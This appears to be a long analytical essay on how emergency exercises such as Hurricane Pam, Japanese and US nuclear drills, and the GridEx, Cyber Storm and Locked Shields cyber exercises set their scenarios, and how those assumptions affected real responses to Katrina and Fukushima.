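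The projected death toll depended heavily on how many people evacuated. IEM's president, Madhu Beriwal, described the method at the hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006). Her staff estimated an evacuation rate for each parish from opinion surveys and studies of how people had behaved in earlier storms. They then asked the parish's emergency manager whether the rate was credible under current plans or should be higher or lower. Overall, they expected 36 per cent of 1.9 million residents and tourists to leave, and from that IEM calculated 61,290 deaths.

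A calculated figure is harder for players to dismiss than a narrative inject such as "thousands are feared dead," which they can treat as the scenario writer's invention. A parish official who thinks that 61,290 is too high has to dispute the storm's track, the depth of the water, or the share of people who stay. The first two came from government forecasters and an approved model, and his own parish had adjusted the third. IEM also broke the consequences down by parish, so each official had a local number to plan for.

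The organisers did all this deliberately. Their slogan was "worst case but plausible", and Fontenot wrote that players who did not believe the consequences would spend the exercise disputing numbers instead of writing plans.

The method mostly worked. Some federal staff from two of FEMA's regional offices still said the death projections were too high, and other players questioned the flood depths, although further analysis with other models gave similar depths. Fontenot says the organisers tried to keep these side conversations to a minimum. The parishes had helped to set the figures and agreed with them, which suggests that consulting people beforehand helped at least as much as the arithmetic. A drawback of the method is that a figure like 61,290 looks far more certain than the estimates that went into it.

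### Projection and outcome

Beriwal's written evidence, *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), lists the Hurricane Pam projections alongside what officials had reported about Katrina by January 2006.

| | Projected for Pam | Reported for Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuated before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | about 1,100, with over 3,000 people missing |
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
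| Flooding in New Orleans | 10–20 feet | up to 20 feet in some areas |
| Levees | overtopped | breached |
| In public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | about 60,000 |
| Without electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Debris in Louisiana | 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons |
| Hospitals | 15% affected across 13 parishes | all in New Orleans affected |

Beriwal calls the similarities between Pam and Katrina eerie, and several are close. But Pam's track put the most damaging part of the hurricane over New Orleans, while Katrina moved faster and passed to the east. Because Katrina produced the same flooding with a milder hit on the city, the match does not necessarily mean the model was right about how the flooding would happen.

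Pam's projected death toll was far higher than Katrina's, which later counts put below 2,000 across all the affected states. In the online forum *Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina*, Beriwal (2005) attributed the difference largely to the evacuation, but that can explain only part of it. The Pam scenario had about 1.2 million people staying and 5 per cent of them dying. If 80 to 90 per cent of residents had left and the same share of the rest had died, the toll would have been roughly 10,000 to 19,000. The remaining gap must come from Katrina being a milder storm than Pam, or from an assumed death rate that was too high. The FEMA staff who doubted the projection may therefore have had good reason, but Katrina cannot settle the question because New Orleans did not take the direct hit that Pam described.

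### The levees and the evacuation

In the designers' scenario, New Orleans flooded because water flowed over the levees without breaking them, whereas in Katrina the levees broke. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the inquiry, said that after FEMA reduced the funding, the state chose to leave out the evacuation before landfall and the possibility of a breach.

The designers put the city under 10 to 20 feet of water but assumed that the levees would stay intact. Water stops coming over an intact levee when the surge falls, but it pours through a breach until the levels even out or someone closes the gap. In a post on the political website Daily Kos, a person who claimed to have worked for IEM and sat in the room that planned how to drain the city recalled hearing no serious talk of levees breaking. The writer also recalled New Orleans officials saying that they could start pumping within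 two to five days. IEM's own estimate for emptying the city was more cautious, at over 30 days, and after Katrina it took 43.

Wayne Fairley, a FEMA regional official who helped design the exercise, said planners had always known that the levees could breach or be overtopped. Nobody at the hearing claimed that a breach had been unthinkable. The omission looks more like a decision about scope than a belief that the levees were sound.

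In August 2005, federal officials had a single test for whether Katrina was an ordinary disaster or the long-feared catastrophe, according to a passage from Christopher Cooper and Robert Block's book *Disaster* quoted in *New Book On Katrina Response Details Confusion Amid The Chaos* (Pearlstein, 2006). They asked whether the levees had been breached or the water had only come over the top. Anyone who had taken Pam's premises seriously would have known that this was a poor test, because water over the top had been enough to kill 61,290 people in the exercise.

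The decision on evacuation is harder to defend. Fontenot and FEMA's regional staff had proposed 14 topics. FEMA found the proposal too expensive, and in April 2004 the state dropped pre-landfall evacuation and five other topics. Some of the reasons were sensible. Beriwal said that every hurricane exercise in the region for 20 or 25 years had been about evacuation, and nobody had yet rehearsed what came after the storm. But Fairley also told Senate staff that the state felt it had evacuation "in hand".

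IEM's own figures contradicted this. If only 36 per cent of people left, the evacuation plan would fail nearly two-thirds of the population. In 2002 FEMA's regional office had also published an estimate that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport. The organisers set aside the subject on which their own scenario was bleakest, so the players had no chance to deny that part of it.

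### Buses without drivers

The hospital manager in the invented town accepted that the water was contaminated but then assumed that tankers would come. The players in the Hurricane Pam exercise took the flood seriously but made a similar assumption.

FEMA's press release *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) reported that the region would need about 1,000 shelters for 100 days. Players had identified 784. State supplies would last the first three to five days, after which the plan relied on federal and other resources. The anonymous writer on Daily Kos remembered FEMA staff promising a million bottles of water a day within 48 hours, and said such promises ended arguments before anyone had planned in depth. Senate investigators do not report those promises, and the writer plainly disliked FEMA. When asked about commitments made at the exercise, Fontenot said he could not speak to verbal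 promises because he had not been in every room.

At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, players agreed that governments should position 600 buses and 1,200 drivers 50 hours before landfall, ready to carry people out after the storm. They marked the buses as "Local/State/Federal" without saying how many each level of government would provide. The players already knew of problems with transport, according to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate investigators' report on Katrina. The head of New Orleans's emergency office told the group that the city had reserved transit and school buses but lacked qualified drivers, and had not finished negotiating with other transport companies. A FEMA logistics official calculated that moving the expected number of evacuees would take 5,000 buses a day. Notes from the final briefing recorded transport planning as less than 10 per cent done.

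No level of government then arranged the buses. New York City's rule that players may use only assets that already exist would not have prevented this, because New Orleans's buses did exist. A controller would have had to ask who would drive them and who could order them to move. Fontenot, who had left the state by then, told the senators that no disaster declaration would have been in place 50 hours before landfall, so the federal government would have had no authority to provide its share. Jesse St. Amant, emergency director of Plaquemines Parish, had asked for such a declaration at the workshop.

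Beriwal explained that the first phase of workshops would produce action plans, and a second phase would check whether the resources existed to carry them out. The second phase never began, so the 600 buses remained a statement of need that readers could mistake for buses already available. Fugate (2017), looking back as an emergency manager, described the same habit in the preparations for Katrina: "We prepared for what we were capable of, and hoped we could scale up."

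Players devised the exercise's best-known plan, a "lily-pad" system in which rescuers would drop people on the nearest high ground and go back for more while a second team moved the survivors to medical care and shelter. During Katrina the first step saved many people, but the second needed ground transport, and some survivors waited for days on dry ground without food or water.

At the hearing, the witnesses agreed that responsibility for evacuation clearly began with the parish, then passed to the state, then to Washington on request. Fairley said officials had followed the plan for the buses, but "it was not successful". Four months later Louisiana held a two-day hurricane drill that included evacuating 1,500 people from a FEMA trailer park near Baton Rouge. The Washington Times (2006) reported that organisers cancelled it midway because, in the words of the local fire chief, the state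 and FEMA "could not agree on who makes the evacuation call".

### Who stayed away

Mark Wallace, who had helped design the exercise at FEMA, told Senate investigators that the poor attendance of key decision-makers had greatly weakened it. He said that FEMA's director, Louisiana's governor and the mayor of New Orleans could have reached binding agreements if they had taken part. Collins contrasted their absence with a terrorism exercise she had watched in 2005, in which two governors and the secretary of homeland security played directly.

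A leader who skips an exercise never has to dispute its premises. Staff can accept on the leader's behalf that the city will flood, but they cannot commit the leader to ordering an evacuation or paying for drivers. In that sense absence works like denial, and it is the easiest kind to overlook because it doesn't disrupt the exercise.

The evidence does not show that the three leaders stayed away because they disbelieved the scenario. Fairley said that FEMA's regional office had asked for the most senior people headquarters could send, and that he was comfortable with those who came. Louisiana's emergency director briefed the governor's office beforehand, but Fontenot did not know whether anyone had invited the governor, and he did not describe a direct invitation to the mayor. The organisers had invited parish emergency managers and let them choose whom to bring, and the venue was almost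 full with over 300 people. When a member of the online forum asked if only one person from the New Orleans government had taken part, Beriwal did not answer the question but said that many people had come from each of the 13 parishes.

FEMA's director, Michael Brown, was also concerned about the danger. After the Asian tsunami of December 2004, his head of response told him that a hurricane in New Orleans might kill more people, and Brown supported paying for more planning. He might have reached that view five months earlier if he had spent a day at the exercise in Baton Rouge.

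### Money and unfinished plans

Louisiana first asked FEMA for help in August 2000. The project stopped and started for years because of budget shortfalls, staff reassignments after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and disputes over its scope. When the money came, FEMA cut the exercise from 14 days to eight. The state wanted a second large event but never got one. Organisers postponed a follow-up session planned for September 2004 because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel. By the time Katrina arrived, FEMA had committed more than $1.5 million to the project, but the players had not yet discussed security, communications or who would be in command.

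The Senate investigators criticised Louisiana as well as FEMA, arguing that the state should have considered covering such small shortfalls itself. They concluded that the response would have been far better if the project had finished earlier, and that officials had done too little to act on the plans they had. In the early hours of 28 August, about a day before landfall, staff at FEMA's national coordination centre searched the Pam plan and found federal tasks that nobody had dealt with.

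### Whether it saved lives

Beriwal told the senators that Hurricane Pam "helped save lives and reduce suffering". She had an interest in saying so, because her company had designed the exercise and was being paid by FEMA to compare Pam with Katrina. Fontenot, who also judged the exercise a success, had joined the company in May 2005.

Her case is strongest on the response after the storm. Rescuers used the lily-pad system. Medical teams set up staging areas that the players had proposed, and by her count almost 100,000 people passed through them. Senate investigators, who had no stake in the company, agreed that the exercise had improved the response. St. Amant also agreed and thought the death toll might otherwise have been higher.

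In her written evidence, Beriwal says that officials were "surely" acting in light of Pam's projected deaths when they urged people to evacuate. Some were certainly aware of the projections, since FEMA's briefing slides two days before landfall compared Katrina with Pam. St. Amant's parish also posted an evacuation guide to every home about a month before the storm, which he credited to the exercise. But the difference between the 36 per cent expected to leave in Pam and the 80 to 90 per cent who left before Katrina does not show that the exercise increased evacuation, because the 36 per cent was a forecast based on earlier storms and local judgement. Beriwal told the senators that 81 per cent of people had left before Hurricane Hugo in 1989, 15 years before Pam. She gave most of the credit for Katrina's evacuation to the forecasters and the media, which seems right.

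## Nuclear emergency drills in Japan and the United States

The planners of Hurricane Pam left out a levee breach although they knew one could happen. Japan's nuclear drills before 2011 had a similar gap. They included accidents that could release radioactive material, but they assumed that everything around the reactor would go on working. The people who ran these drills had more to lose by correcting that assumption. The government and the power companies had long told the public that reactors were safe and that the country needed them, yet every year the same officials had to act as though a reactor had failed.

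### The safety myth

Japanese critics use the phrase "safety myth" for the belief that a serious nuclear accident could not happen in Japan. Such an accident began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco) plant Fukushima Daiichi. Two official inquiries examined why nobody had been ready. The cabinet appointed the Investigation Committee, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which published its findings in 2012 in *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*.

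The Diet's commission concluded that regulators and power companies had shared the premise that the plants were already safe. They avoided, softened or postponed anything that contradicted it, including new research and rules. Tepco feared that stricter rules would keep its existing reactors idle and leave it unable to defend its past safety claims in court. The regulators worried about the same lawsuits because they had approved the plants.

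In 1993 the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government body, decided that nobody needed to plan for a long loss of all alternating current at a plant. The Diet's commission found that the Nuclear Safety Commission had asked the power companies to write the justification. By 2006 Tepco and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), both knew that a tsunami higher than the ground at Fukushima Daiichi would cut off all its power. Tepco put off the remedy, and NISA did not clearly order it to act.

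An exercise scenario can also be quoted in a lawsuit. If a drill had begun with seawater flooding the generators, a lawyer suing Tepco could have asked why the company rehearsed an event it considered impossible. The commission gives no example of this, but the motives it describes would have applied to drills as much as to rules.

Experts disagreed about the risk of a large tsunami off Fukushima. In July 2002 a government research body warned that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. According to the Investigation Committee's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, another government panel met 17 times between 2003 and 2006 to choose the earthquakes that disaster planners should prepare for, and it left this one out. The panel's secretariat had classified areas of the sea floor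 by their past earthquakes and put off a decision on areas that had none. Seismologists told the Investigation Committee that many of them had expected earthquakes to repeat old patterns. One of them, Kunihiko Shimazaki, had disagreed, arguing that the historical record was too short to rule anything out.

The seismologists based their forecast on four centuries of records and a respectable theory, so it was much better than the works manager's, which relied on thirty quiet years. The seismologists' forecast could help planners decide how much to spend on a sea wall. But a drill costs little, and it is meant partly to prepare people for cases where the forecast is wrong.

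Between 1992 and about 2002, Japanese power companies drew up voluntary measures for severe accidents, but these covered only causes inside the plant, such as mechanical failure and human error. Regulators had meant to extend them to earthquakes and tsunamis but never did.

The missing scenario had already occurred in July 2007, when an earthquake struck Tepco's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Niigata Prefecture. Niigata Prefecture's *「中越沖地震における原子力施設に関する調査・対策委員会」における新潟県危機管理監の発言内容をお知らせします* (2007) records the failures that the prefecture's crisis manager listed for a government committee two weeks later. The plant's own fire brigade had not functioned, hydrants were faulty and staff could not use the emergency response room. Television viewers around the world saw flames and black smoke pouring from a transformer with nobody near it fighting the fire.

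The day after he spoke, government auditors began to examine how the state would cope with a nuclear plant damaged by a major earthquake. They questioned 13 ministries and agencies, as well as power companies and local governments, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *原子力の防災業務に関する行政評価・監視 結果報告書（第一次）* (2008). Officials were therefore studying the combination of earthquake and reactor accident by 2008, but NISA's request for a review of such combined disasters did not reach the government's central disaster council until 8 March 2011, three days before the tsunami.

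### The prime minister's drill of October 2010

Prime Minister Naoto Kan led Japan's national nuclear disaster drill on 21 October 2010 from his office in Tokyo. *FY2010 Nuclear Energy Disaster Prevention Drill* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2010) describes a scenario in which the system supplying water to Reactor 3 at the Hamaoka plant, in Shizuoka Prefecture, broke down, the reactor lost its cooling, and radioactive material escaped from the site.

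The industry minister, Akihiro Ohata, reported the accident to Kan and gave him a draft of the public notice and instructions. Kan declared a nuclear emergency and chaired a meeting of the emergency headquarters. He then held a video conference with the head of the local headquarters, the governor and the mayors of four nearby cities. When they asked for help, he ordered the local headquarters to act promptly.

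The drill's planners imagined the kind of accident that happened less than five months later, when a real plant lost its cooling and released radioactive material. But the official account of the drill mentions no earthquake, tsunami or loss of power. In the scenario, a piece of equipment failed, and the roads, telephones and town halls outside the plant apparently worked as usual. An earthquake was the obvious way for such an accident to begin, because Hamaoka is on the Pacific coast, in a region where Japanese planners had expected a great earthquake for decades.

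The planners had made the same kind of assumption as the hospital manager and written it into the scenario, so no player had to deny anything. Controllers who challenge players' assumptions would not have caught this one, because they had made it themselves.

The drill also seems to have given Kan little to decide. In the official account, he receives a proposal, approves it and responds quickly to requests. Nothing in it suggests that anyone gave him conflicting information or asked him to choose between bad options.

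### What the drills had left out

The government's emergency manual, like the scenario, relied on a working "off-site centre" near the damaged plant. The Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* notes that the local headquarters was supposed to be inside it. In March 2011 the centre did not function adequately, and officials could not carry out the measures in the manual. The designated substitute, the city hall in Minamisoma, was fully occupied by staff dealing with the earthquake. If the scenario had included an earthquake, someone would have had a reason to ask who else would need the city hall.

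Kan's declaration of an emergency went much less smoothly than in the October drill. The plant met the legal conditions at about 15:36 on 11 March, and at about 17:42 the new industry minister, Banri Kaieda, asked Kan to approve the declaration. Officials could not adequately answer Kan's questions about the state of the reactors and the law. At about 18:12 he left for a meeting of party leaders. He approved the declaration soon after returning, and the government issued it at 19:03, while the fuel in Unit 1 was without cooling.

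The Investigation Committee thought the prime minister should have declared the emergency first and asked for details afterwards. That is fair, but any prime minister might ask the same questions. A drill in which the leader signs whatever the minister brings gives officials no practice in answering such questions.

One failure is harder to blame on the scenario, because the annual drill included the step that was missed. By law the prime minister can delegate some of his powers to the head of the local headquarters. On 11 March NISA's staff took the draft notice of delegation into Kan's office with the declaration but failed to ask him to approve it. The local headquarters repeatedly asked what had happened to the notice, then made evacuation decisions as though the powers had been delegated. The committee could not fully explain the lapse, but suspected that the staff were in chaos and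 did not grasp how important the step was. Staff can forget a step they rehearse every year if the drill never shows what goes wrong without it.

The drill had also connected Kan by video to the governor and the mayors. During the accident, he and his advisers learned only on 15 March, when they visited Tepco, that its head office already had a video link to the plant.

The operators of Unit 1 had to work out whether its isolation condenser, a cooling system that relies on natural circulation, was running. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission found that they had no manual for operating it in these conditions and too little training. International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2026) adds that the operators were coming to believe it had stopped, but the plant's emergency headquarters never learned that this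 was the control room's shared view.

Residents learned of the accident late. At 21:23, when the government ordered everyone within three kilometres to leave, only about a fifth of people in the plant's host towns knew about it. Many people within ten kilometres learned of it at 05:44 the next morning, when the government told them to leave too. Planners had prepared for evacuation only within eight to ten kilometres, which they believed would be enough even for an accident far worse than they expected.

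Even during the disaster, officials were uneasy about putting a hypothetical scenario in writing. On 22 March Kan asked Shunsuke Kondo, the chairman of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, to work out the worst that could still happen. Kondo delivered an outline three days later, but Kan's adviser Goshi Hosono did not publish it. The Investigation Committee saw a danger that the public would mistake the scenario for real events, and declined to call his decision inappropriate. It added that officials can publish such a scenario if they explain its assumptions carefully. Drill organisers face the same choice, but have much more time to explain their assumptions.

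In the English summary from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, put much of the blame on a mindset he thought was found all over Japan. The evidence about lawsuits and idle reactors suggests a cause less specific to Japan, since companies and regulators anywhere may hesitate to rehearse an event if doing so contradicts what they have told a court.

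### Japanese drills since the accident

After the Fukushima accident, the government extended the zone in which local authorities must plan for a nuclear emergency to about 30 kilometres. Niigata Prefecture's *原発事故に関する３つの検証について* (2018) states the new premise that accidents can happen, even at a plant that is not running, and that protection has to start from there. Niigata's officials also refused to discuss restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa until they had investigated the causes of the accident, its effects on health and daily life, and methods of safe evacuation. Accepting the premise supported a position they already held, whereas it would have undermined the position of Tepco and the regulators before 2011.

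Scenarios now begin with earthquakes. In November 2019, Japan's national drill, held for the Shimane plant, lasted three days for the first time. According to the Cabinet Office, the headquarters for natural disasters and the headquarters for nuclear emergencies held a joint meeting. Such a meeting would let officials find out if both headquarters planned to use the same city hall.

Niigata Prefecture went further in January 2021 by adding snow to the scenario. Its *原子力防災訓練（冬季避難訓練）について* (2021) describes an earthquake that causes an accident at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and brings down the walls of snow along the cleared roads, cutting off a hamlet. Soldiers in a light snow vehicle took an injured person to a helicopter. In the second part, after a simulated release, they evacuated the residents in larger snow vehicles. The drill lasted 70 minutes and involved about 50 officials and soldiers and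 four residents. Though small, it tested a specific way an evacuation plan can fail.

The prefecture's main drills are much larger and more repetitive. In November 2021 an earthquake struck, Unit 7, the only reactor running, shut itself down, and it then lost first some and then all of its core cooling. The core was damaged and radiation rose until some residents had to move away. The drill of October 2022 opened with the same earthquake, the same reactor and the same loss of cooling in two steps, as a comparison of Niigata Prefecture's *令和３年度新潟県原子力防災訓練について* (2022) with Niigata Prefecture's *令和４年度 新潟県原子力防災訓練について* (2023) makes clear. Anyone who took part in both would have known what was coming. (In reality no reactor at the plant was running in either year, so players also had to accept a restart that the prefecture had not yet agreed to.)

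The prefecture counted about 194,800 participants over five days in 2022, but about 193,000 of them were residents of the area covered by the indoor sheltering drill. About 1,000 residents practised evacuating or moving away, alongside some 800 officials and other staff.

TEPCO's drills at the plant have changed too. Its *防災訓練実施結果報告書* (2022) describes a February 2022 drill in which the company assumed a large earthquake, followed by the loss of all alternating current and of the means of getting water into the reactor. In 1993, regulators had told operators that they need not consider a similar scenario.

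TEPCO also grades itself, and in its *防災訓練の結果の概要* (2022) the plant's aims include reaching that year's target rank on three indicators: protecting on-site emergency workers, setting goals at the emergency headquarters, and notifying the authorities reliably. Head office had to give the regulator quick and accurate information in a drill that combined an earthquake with a fire.

Notification was a sensible thing to grade. When a real earthquake struck in June 2019, Tepco sent the city of Kashiwazaki a fax with wrong information about the state of the plant. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which replaced NISA after the accident, confirmed to the mayor in *柏崎市長からの要望書への回答について* (2019) that Tepco had given it the same wrong information. It said it would question Tepco and give it guidance. The mistake did no great harm, but it shows why a good rank in a drill is weaker evidence than a company's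 performance in a real earthquake.

Scoring an exercise creates another problem, because players can aim for the score, as cyber exercises show more clearly. The International House of Japan inquiry describes a broader version of this problem in Japanese nuclear safety since 2011, which it calls "homework" regulation. Power companies aim to meet the regulator's requirements, believe they are safe once they have, and offer the public "peace of mind". On this account, the old belief in absolute safety survived the accident, with a longer list of requirements attached. George Apostolakis, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, complained to the inquiry about the cost and said the Japanese authority was "really killing the industry".

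The safeguards centre at Tokai, a small nuclear facility, has tried to keep its emergency drill from becoming a routine chore by splitting it into two parts. The Nuclear Material Control Center's *防災訓練実施結果の原子力規制委員会への報告について* (2022) describes the drill, which follows a format presented at a Nuclear Regulation Authority meeting in August 2021. In the first part, staff respond to a realistic scenario. In the second, they practise the notifications that the nuclear emergency law requires. Because the organisers test the notifications separately, they don't have to make the accident implausibly severe for a small site just to include them.

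Japan still holds national drills. The Cabinet Office's *令和７年度原子力総合防災訓練 訓練参加者アンケート集計結果* reports a survey that asked participants in the fiscal 2025 drill, among other things, whether they had met its goals. Participants can say whether they completed their tasks, but they are less likely to notice anything the planners left out.

### Why American exercises always ended in a release

American regulators had the opposite problem. Nearly all their exercises included a release of radioactive material, and players had learned to expect one.

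Operators of American nuclear plants must hold a full-scale exercise with state and local officials at least every two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) evaluates the plant's staff, and FEMA evaluates the officials. In an emergency, the staff must classify the event at one of four levels of increasing severity: "notification of unusual event", "alert", "site area emergency" and "general emergency".

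The companies write the scenarios with state and local agencies, and they have done it many times. In the NRC's *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011), the commission explained that they designed each scenario to show every key function in a way that made evaluation easy. As a result, almost all the exercises shared four features:

- The plant's staff could not stop the accident before a release.
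- The release came after they had declared a general emergency.
- The release ended before the exercise did.
- The emergency climbed through the classes in order.

Organisers have a practical reason for each feature. The accident has to become serious so that evaluators can watch county officials order an evacuation and hospitals receive contaminated patients. If an engineer repaired a pump in the first hour, several hundred people would have nothing to do. If the emergency jumped straight to the highest class, evaluators would miss the steps in between. The leak has to stop in time for the exercise to end on schedule.

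Together, though, they make an unlikely accident. The NRC called the timing improbable and said the usual mechanism, in which the containment around the reactor leaks intermittently, was unlikely. It was more concerned about preconditioning, the habit that led the fictional chief of staff to call the police too soon.

The harm differs from one player to another. A county official who knows that a general emergency is coming can half-write the evacuation order during the alert and so appear to respond quickly. In a real accident she would have to read the plant's data, which she may never have practised. An engineer, the player with the best chance of preventing a real release, learns that repairs are pointless because his fail whatever he does. Another player may assume that the highest emergency class always comes before the radiation, and so be slow to believe an early reading.

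In May 2012, more than 400 people in Iowa took part in a two-day exercise at the Duane Arnold plant. In the scenario, a truck with mechanical trouble ran into the plant, and events ended with a radioactive release. *Nuclear emergency planning overhaul draws fire* (DeWitte, 2012) quotes NRC spokeswoman Viktoria Mytling, who said such scenarios had become "rote" and that "everybody knows it's going to end up in a radioactive release".

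Players could be misled without disputing the scenario, simply by believing it too completely. A Japanese player in 2010 could come away thinking that an accident would leave the rest of the country working, and an American player could come away thinking that an accident would unfold in four orderly steps.

### The 2011 rule

The attacks of 11 September 2001 started the change. In February 2002 the NRC ordered the operators of all 104 American power reactors to strengthen their precautions. It then watched exercises built around armed attacks and found that they made demands that ordinary drills did not. In an accident, staff normally assemble, account for everyone and go to the emergency facilities. During an attack, those movements could get them killed, including the people who know how to cool the reactor. Repair crews may face locked doors, fires and unsecured rooms. Managers have to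 choose between protecting equipment and letting guards clear the way to it.

All the operators said they would add such drills voluntarily. Separately, in June 2006, the commissioners told their staff to develop scenarios with the Department of Homeland Security that would avoid "anticipatory responses associated with preconditioning". The scenarios were to include releases ranging from little or nothing to large, and a variety of events, including attacks. The commissioners also asked the staff to share their experience of "negative training", meaning exercises that teach the wrong habit.

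The NRC staff considered leaving both matters to the industry but decided against it because the agency could not make voluntary changes permanent or consistent across all plants. The NRC published the final rule in November 2011, after 11 public meetings on the draft and 687 comments. Scenarios now have to vary, and NRC voting records list attacks and "other scenario variations" among the new requirements. An exercise can also end without any release of radioactive material.

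The old formula existed because organisers needed to see every key skill, and they still did. The commissioners therefore told the staff to define an exercise cycle and the minimum functions that players must demonstrate during it, according to an NRC instruction on the draft rule. Evaluators could then look for each skill at some point in the cycle, so no single exercise had to include them all. The cycle lasts eight years and, according to the NRC, includes one full-scale exercise with an attack.

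Greenpeace and the Union of Concerned Scientists criticised the rule, and some news reports treated the change as a weakening. Exercises without a release do give ambulance crews, hospitals and the towns that receive evacuees less practice, because no one has to leave home. The old formula gave them that practice every time, but it also taught everyone else what to expect.

Critics also thought the NRC had missed the lesson of Fukushima, which happened while the agency was finishing the rule. John Rachow, a doctor in Iowa who had led Physicians for Social Responsibility, told DeWitte that floods and tornadoes can cut off the outside power that a plant needs for cooling, and objected that the basic evacuation zone was still ten miles. The NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, replied that Japan would probably offer lessons for emergency planning but that this was no reason to delay improvements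 already under way.

The NRC's staff relied on companies' existing habits to cover natural disasters. In emails published by NIRS, an anti-nuclear organisation, a staff member explained that experienced inspectors had seen companies regularly include natural disasters in their scenarios. That may well be true, but the commission had refused to rely on the industry's voluntary efforts to cover armed attack.

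### Whether the rule worked

Nobody appears to have compared how players behaved before and after the rule. The NRC had not measured preconditioning beforehand either. It inferred the likely effect on players from the scenarios, which were plainly repetitive. It wrote cautiously that responders "may be preconditioned" and that the change would reverse "any trend" in that direction.

The closest thing to a record of real performance is a set of 13 cases, found by the NRC between 2000 and 2009, in which a plant's staff declared an emergency late or not at all during an actual event. These cases don't disprove preconditioning, although players who had learned to expect escalation might seem more likely to declare too early. An unusual event at a real plant rarely looks like the opening of an exercise, so staff waiting for the familiar signs could miss it. The cases also don't show that varied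 scenarios would have helped, and the NRC dealt with late declarations in a separate part of the rule.

Some testimony also supports the old exercises. Michael Goldberg, who ran emergency management in Linn County, Iowa, told DeWitte that almost the same group of responders had handled the Cedar River flood of June 2008, and that they felt much readier because of their many drills for the Duane Arnold plant. No one in the county died. Goldberg had helped to run those drills, so he is not a neutral source, but his explanation is plausible. The responders had learned who did what and whom to ring, which did not depend on a realistic reactor scenario.

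The eight-year cycle may bring back some of the predictability that the rule was meant to remove. A plant that holds only the minimum number of exercises has four in each cycle, and one must include an attack. If the first three do not, managers can work out that the fourth will.

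## GridEx, Cyber Storm and Locked Shields

Players in a cyber exercise often know better than the organisers whether the scenario could happen. An engineer told in an inject that hackers have broken in through her company's web portal may reply, perhaps correctly, that the company closed the portal last year. Nuclear regulators struggled with scenarios that were too narrow or too familiar. Cyber organisers also have to write one attack that hundreds of organisations with different defences will believe.

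### The three exercises

GridEx is the main security exercise for North America's electricity industry. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the continent's grid, has run it every two years since 2011 through its information-sharing centre, E-ISAC. The latest, GridEx VIII, took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a tabletop exercise the next day, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). SecurityWeek (2025) reported that more than 370 organisations took part, up from over 250 in 2023. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) reported that the scenario featured a sporting event, drones and military threats.

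Cyber Storm is the US government's national cyber exercise, which CISA runs about every two years. In April 2024, over 2,200 people took part in Cyber Storm IX from their own workplaces, while a control cell ran the event from CISA's headquarters. CISA's after-action report, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), describes a fictional group, the NS9 Snakes, that broke into organisations through badly configured cloud services and mainly targeted food and agriculture. CISA scheduled Cyber Storm X for autumn 2026, with 2,000 participants, according to HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* (2026).

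Locked Shields is a cyber defence exercise that the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn has organised every year since 2010. National teams, known as Blue Teams, defend virtual networks against real attacks by a Red Team, and the organisers score them. In April 2026 more than 4,000 people from 41 nations took part, and a joint team from Latvia and Singapore came first of 16, according to *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (2026), published by LMT, a Latvian telecoms group with staff on the winning team.

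| | GridEx | Cyber Storm | Locked Shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players defend | their own organisation | their own organisation | a virtual national network |
| An attack succeeds because | an inject says so | an inject says so | the Red Team gets in |
| Players can easily dispute | whether it could happen to them | whether it could happen to them | the scoring and the realism of the network |

A Locked Shields player can't argue that the firewall would have stopped the intruder, because everyone can see whether it did. In GridEx and Cyber Storm, the break-in is only described to players, so they can always claim that it would have failed. But players in those two exercises respond as their own organizations, while Locked Shields players spend two days defending an invented country's power grid and learn little about whether their own employer's backups work.

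### Why players dispute cyber attacks

In *Pathologies of Obfuscation* (Atlantic Council, 2021), Nina Kollars and Benjamin Schechter, who teach at the US Naval War College, applied the pathologies list to cyber war games. They found two features of cyber conflict that make players doubt what they are told.

Software, laws and responsibilities in cyberspace change quickly between games, whereas a designer setting a game in the Pacific can assume that the ocean works as it did last time. The College ran a war game on critical infrastructure in 2017 and again in 2019, and between the two games the financial sector moved rapidly to cloud computing. An organiser who spends 18 months preparing an exercise, as CISA did for Cyber Storm IX, may describe a network that players no longer use.

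No agreed data exist on what cyber weapons do, because security companies keep what they learn from clients private and the military's data are classified. War gamers can estimate how often a cruise missile hits its target, but they can't do the same for malware. Kollars and Schechter conclude that any table of cyber effects is "instantly suspect".

They recommend being open about how the control cell will judge attacks and giving less technical detail. If an inject names a specific flaw, an expert can object that her company has fixed it, but she has less to dispute if it says only that the attackers have an administrator's password. Simple rules also help players who know little about computing take part. This advice is based on early impressions from designing and watching games, not on a test of whether players objected less.

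### What the public record contains

The after-action reports contain little about players who rejected the scenario. CISA based its Cyber Storm IX report on observers' notes, questionnaires and debriefs. The report's eight findings cover matters such as cloud security, reporting to the government and personal contacts, and none is about whether players accepted the premises. NERC released its lessons from GridEx VIII on 2 March 2026. The American Public Power Association (2026) lists their contents as recommendations, observations, the scenario, participation figures and improvements for GridEx IX in 2027, and mentions no disputes over realism.

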